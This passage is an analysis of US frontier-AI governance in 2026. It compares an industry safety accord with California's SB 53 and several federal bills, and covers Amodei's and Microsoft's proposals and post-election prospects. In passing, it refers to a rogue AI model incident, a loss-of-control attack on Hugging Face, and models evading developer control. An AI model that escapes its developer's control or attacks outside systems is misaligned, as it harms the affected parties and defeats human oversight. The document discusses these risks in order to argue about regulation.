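California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So far, this has not made changes easier to follow. Companies failed to properly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions Zhu examined from before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but changes probably remain hard to follow because a company can justify a revision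 in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list, and Anthropic's marked-up copies show that a company can produce one.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. This made part of the companies' voluntary July commitments mandatory. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Nobody had formally withdrawn the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the order, but by then no one in the government was asking whether the companies kept them.

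## Self-regulation or binding law

People in the debate over the accord disagree about whether anyone should be able to force AI companies to do what it asks, but hardly any of them think the companies should do less. The Trump administration prefers to rely on promises. Its proposed framework for legislation would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

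The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord one of the warmer responses it received. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described it as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

The accord does not settle two questions that Londono discussed elsewhere that month. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that a federal framework should replace the costly and confusing patchwork of state laws. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and put free expression at risk. Settling either would probably take an act of Congress, so even a supporter of the accord has reasons to want a law.

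### The arguments for self-regulation

Frontier models change faster than statutes, but a company can change its own rules in days. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. If developers learn to reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, dangerous models could fall outside that definition. A law that named particular safeguards could also hold developers to old methods after better ones appeared. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

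Legislators can meet much of this objection by leaving the details to an agency. The bill would give a new official at the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The official could raise the computing threshold but apparently not lower it, so training that needs less computing would remain a problem. In a document on an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also proposed licensing private organisations to assess developers. It called these organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

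Companies also hold most of the expertise. The federal government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about a tenth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release on the grounds that testing does little if the testers cannot keep up. Developers could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would bind them only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

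But Congress can pay for more staff. The Federation of American Scientists credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations despite poor funding, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Officials also know things that companies do not. OpenAI's own *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the government's access to classified intelligence and its expertise in defending against biological and chemical weapons.

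Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what to do about the results. Experts at OpenAI knew that its monitoring was inadequate, and executives turned them down.

Rules could also become the "moat" against smaller rivals that Darren Kimura described. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by giving larger companies more duties. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model, but only those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need an annual audit. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would undergo continuous outside assessment.

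These thresholds protect start-ups fairly well, though a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any revenue would not be audited. Self-regulation can also favour large firms. Six of them now have a standing arrangement to set safety standards together, and smaller developers have no vote on them.

The administration mainly argues that if American developers wait for permission while Chinese ones do not, the country with less regard for safety or civil liberties could end up with the most powerful models. Jensen Huang made a version of this argument in November 2025, when he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race and complained that American states could produce 50 sets of new rules. A month later he said that regulating AI state by state would bring the industry to a halt, and that federal regulation would be wisest. His objection to state rules supports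 a single national law at least as much as the accord.

How much a law would help China depends on how long it delayed American models and how large the American lead is. Audits and incident reports need not delay anything, because developers can keep training models in the meantime. A test before release might take weeks. If America is "leading by a lot", as Trump says, it would still be ahead after a delay of a few weeks. The argument that a law would help China is much stronger if the lead is very short. A law could also protect the lead. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to say how they protect their model weights from theft, which none of the accord's pledges requires.

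Huang also has a commercial interest in fast development, because Nvidia sells the chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties questioned him in early December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. A steady supply of advanced chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a few weeks of safety tests in California would.

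### What nuclear power suggests

Self-regulation has worked in some dangerous industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that groups of companies had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit all the plants and compare their performance, and the chief executives see one another's results. The operators had a strong motive to take this seriously because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position, since most Americans who read about a rogue model this summer probably did not distinguish carefully between its maker and other AI companies.

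But nuclear operators also had a government regulator, and it took an order from that regulator to make the company that ran Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, fix its management. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then condemned the company's management in a letter to its directors, and senior executives left.

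The signatories' regular meetings could grow into something like the nuclear institute. That would take inspectors who visit every company and a rule that all six chief executives see the results. None of this requires a law, but the accord has no equivalent of the regulator that can close a nuclear plant.

### The arguments for binding law

Competition can put a careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each need three months to test a new model properly. Neither falls behind if both do the tests, but if only one does, its rival sells a comparable model three months earlier and keeps many of the customers. Each might skip the tests for fear of being the only one to do them, even if it would prefer that both test. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blamed such "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions, according to Rugaber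 and colleagues. He thought the only way to reduce the harm was to change those dynamics and use legal liability and regulation.

The accord would solve this problem if the six companies, which all made the same promises, could see whether their rivals were keeping them. But most of the evidence goes to each company's own directors. A law requiring public reports and inspections would give a careful developer more confidence that its rivals were being careful too. It would slow the race but not end it, because it would not bind developers that operate only abroad.

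Pascal's other argument was that the American public bears the consequences of these decisions. A developer that skips a test gains time, while any damage may fall on a hospital or bank that never bought its product. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. The companies already face lawsuits and bad publicity, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability would leave victims with most of the loss in the worst cases. This is a reason to check models before an accident instead of relying on courts afterwards.

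Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He wanted assurance that the leading laboratories' intentions matched the public's interest, and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, also wanted the laboratories to make decisions in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, 2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

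The third argument is that a promise without a penalty fails when it becomes hard to keep. Earlier pledges support this, since several developers weakened their promises to pause as their models approached the danger thresholds. After Trump's June order, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that "just trust the companies" had "never been a viable policy".

In September, two weeks before the accord, his institute signed a letter to Senate leaders with many other groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits that companies could not refuse, and freedom for the states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

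Senator Adam Schiff of California compared AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that the past decade had shown what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. The comparison is fair as a warning about delay, though a rogue AI agent can do its damage in a weekend rather than over years, as social media did.

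Penalties only work if they are large enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial to a company raising tens of billions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation lasting a year. That is still a small share of a large developer's budget, but probably enough for its directors to take seriously.

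A more serious objection is that officials may misuse their power. Londono's warning applies here, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that it is plausible. But officials can already put pressure on companies without a law. In its August framework, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has a reason to make the current system look arbitrary, but Hashim and colleagues also treat approval by the administration as the existing practice. If they are right, a good statute would also limit the government by requiring it to state its criteria and give companies a way to appeal.

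### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei signed the accord but wants much more. He has called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground aircraft that prove unsafe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would allow time to find hidden faults that the model could otherwise pass on to its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

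Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the wait. As an experiment, it will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it in capabilities research. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei would accept a much longer wait if his rivals had to observe it too, so the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests how much competition matters.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the regulator meant to supervise it, often to keep out competitors. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic could comply with rules that would be difficult for a smaller developer, and it would surely help write them.

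Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

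Advocates of AI safety were furious about Anthropic's leaked bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic replied that the bill represented policies it had openly supported since June, but then promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

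The draft supports half of Sacks's charge. Anthropic tried to shape the law to suit itself, but mostly by narrowing the government's power, which would do little to keep out rivals. Amodei's November plan is stricter. If helping to write the rules that govern your own company counts as capture, the accord is a clearer case, since Mark Zuckerberg drafted it.

### Microsoft's proposals

Microsoft did not sign the accord, and in December it called for stronger checks. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) describes AI development as a race "being run without rules". The company wants three layers of checks: tests by the developer, assessments by qualified outsiders and, for the most advanced models, mandatory government testing before release. The accord covers the first two layers.

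Microsoft also wants legal limits on AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The limits would tighten as the systems became more capable and independent. Congress would give the government authority in advance to demand more information or more safeguards, and eventually to restrict a developer's access to computing power. Sellers of computing power would have to identify their large customers. For the riskiest systems, Microsoft wants a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause or shut it down.

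Some of this would cost Microsoft money, because it is one of the largest sellers of computing power. Other parts would mainly affect companies whose models are more advanced than its own. Microsoft's position still weakens the claim that the whole industry thinks promises are enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now all asked for mandatory rules, though each would write them differently.

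### The law in California and the bills in Congress

New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Three serious proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a broader bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that broader bill with the state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

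| | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the developer | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The state, mainly through published documents and incident reports | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve the model first |
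| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the commerce secretary does not block it |

Each would add something different to the accord's four commitments. The FRONTIER Act details below come from the bill's July version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, leaves stronger state laws in place.

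**Internal controls.** The accord and SB 53 both let developers write their own rules, though SB 53 requires them to publish and follow those rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

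The laws also cover what happens when controls fail, which the accord leaves to the company. As enacted, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California. However, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face probably would not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would shorten the deadline to 72 hours, and three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Under that rule, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the Australian breach for almost four weeks, though it would have reported to the US government, not the Australian government.

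The accord tells a company to "empower" its internal team. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would add government evaluators who test models before the company uses them, even internally. Unlike the company's own employees, these evaluators would belong to a government department that executives could not overrule.

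SB 53 does not require an external audit. The FRONTIER Act would require one every year, with a redacted version of the report for the public. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. The organisation would have to judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, not just whether its controls worked as intended. Alder's review of 200 alerts in the Larkspur example would not be enough.

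The bill defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is close to Sam Altman's argument for accepting some harms, and an assessor would face the same shortage of reliable numbers. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the July version would begin too late unless developers kept records as events happened and verification was truly independent. The bill would at least have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

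**The board committee**

SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors the warnings employees send through the anonymous channel at least once a quarter. The FRONTIER Act would send audit reports to federal officials and to any state attorney general who asked, so directors would no longer be the only people outside management to read those reports.

The federal proposals would also help where a founder controls the board. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The company could appeal, but defying an order could cost it $10 million a day. Under the MONITOR Act, the board could not release a model without government approval. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended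 actions against outsiders, which would give directors a financial reason to ask about the controls.

### After the November elections

AI legislation had stalled in Congress before the midterms. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had several proposals, including a "kill switch" bill and a ban on superintelligence, but expected none to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

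Democrats then won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races but strong legislation had become much more likely. The leading federal drafts of the summer and early autumn would all have overridden at least some state laws, but none of the three December proposals would override a stronger state law.

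Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, so the bills need Republican support. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter rules. One obvious bargain would be a federal law with real powers in exchange for preemption of state laws, which the administration, Huang and the Cato Institute all want. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September would oppose that bargain.

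Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. Maloy said companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and stressed that states could keep their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, helped lead the original FRONTIER Act and is still talking to Trahan, but has not formally joined the revised bill.

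Timing is another obstacle. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028.
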